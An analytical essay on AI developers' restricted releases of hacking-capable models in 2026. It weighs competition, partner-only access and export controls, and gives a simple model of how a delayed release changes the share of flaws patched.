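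Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after writing that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards, which looks inconsistent. The launch is better explained by Fable blocking most of the hacking than by competition lowering the standard, though a critic could reasonably suspect the latter. Competition probably affected when Anthropic sold the model more than how much hacking it allowed.

Competition may also have led Anthropic to widen access in autumn, though its effect can't be separated from those of better classifiers and falling costs, which made wider access easier at the same time. Anthropic opened applications for Mythos on 6 October, a week after it published its analysis of GLM-5.3. But it had announced in June that it planned to expand the verification program, and a new application process takes longer than a week to design.

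The White House pushed against wider access in April and again in June, so Anthropic and OpenAI might have widened it sooner if they had responded only to each other.

Competition has not ended restricted releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced restrictions on new models on 1 September, around the time GLM-5.3's weights became available. Restriction still made sense because their newest models were well ahead again. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 222 times on ExploitBench, more than four times GLM-5.3's total. Partners therefore get a new head start with each version they receive, but those left with Mythos Preview have a tool that attackers can now roughly match for the price of the hardware.

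### Does one company's restraint help if others don't follow?

Partner-only release helps defenders until a rival releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards. Anthropic's restraint did not stop competitors from releasing GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.3, but it meant that attackers had no public version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak in April. Defenders gained between three weeks and almost five months, depending on how much protection GPT-5.5's safeguards gave.

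One company can prolong the advantage more when fewer rivals are close behind. Suppose each rival independently has a constant chance of releasing such a model each month and would take 12 months on average. With *n* rivals, the average wait for the first release is 12/*n* months. Four rivals give three months, and if one of them decides never to release, the wait rises to four. If flaws take 90 days on average to patch, that extra month raises the share fixed from 63% to 74%. With only two rivals, the same decision would add six months.

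Real developers don't act independently, and some copy each other's caution. Z.ai's early access for security partners resembled Glasswing but lasted only two weeks. Under the same 90-day assumption, delaying the weights from day 129 to day 143 would have let defenders fix another 3.4% of the original flaws. That is a small public benefit, and Z.ai gave up very little to provide it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

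Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's open model. A rule like this stops Moonshot from releasing a model better at hacking than any already available, and does little harm to its business. But the least cautious developer sets the limit, and each time that developer raises it, the rule allows everyone who follows it to release more capable models too.

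A government could impose a limit that doesn't move in this way. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. If officials treated published weights as exports, the rules could apply to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek alike, so none would lose customers to the others by holding back. The rules wouldn't affect copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.
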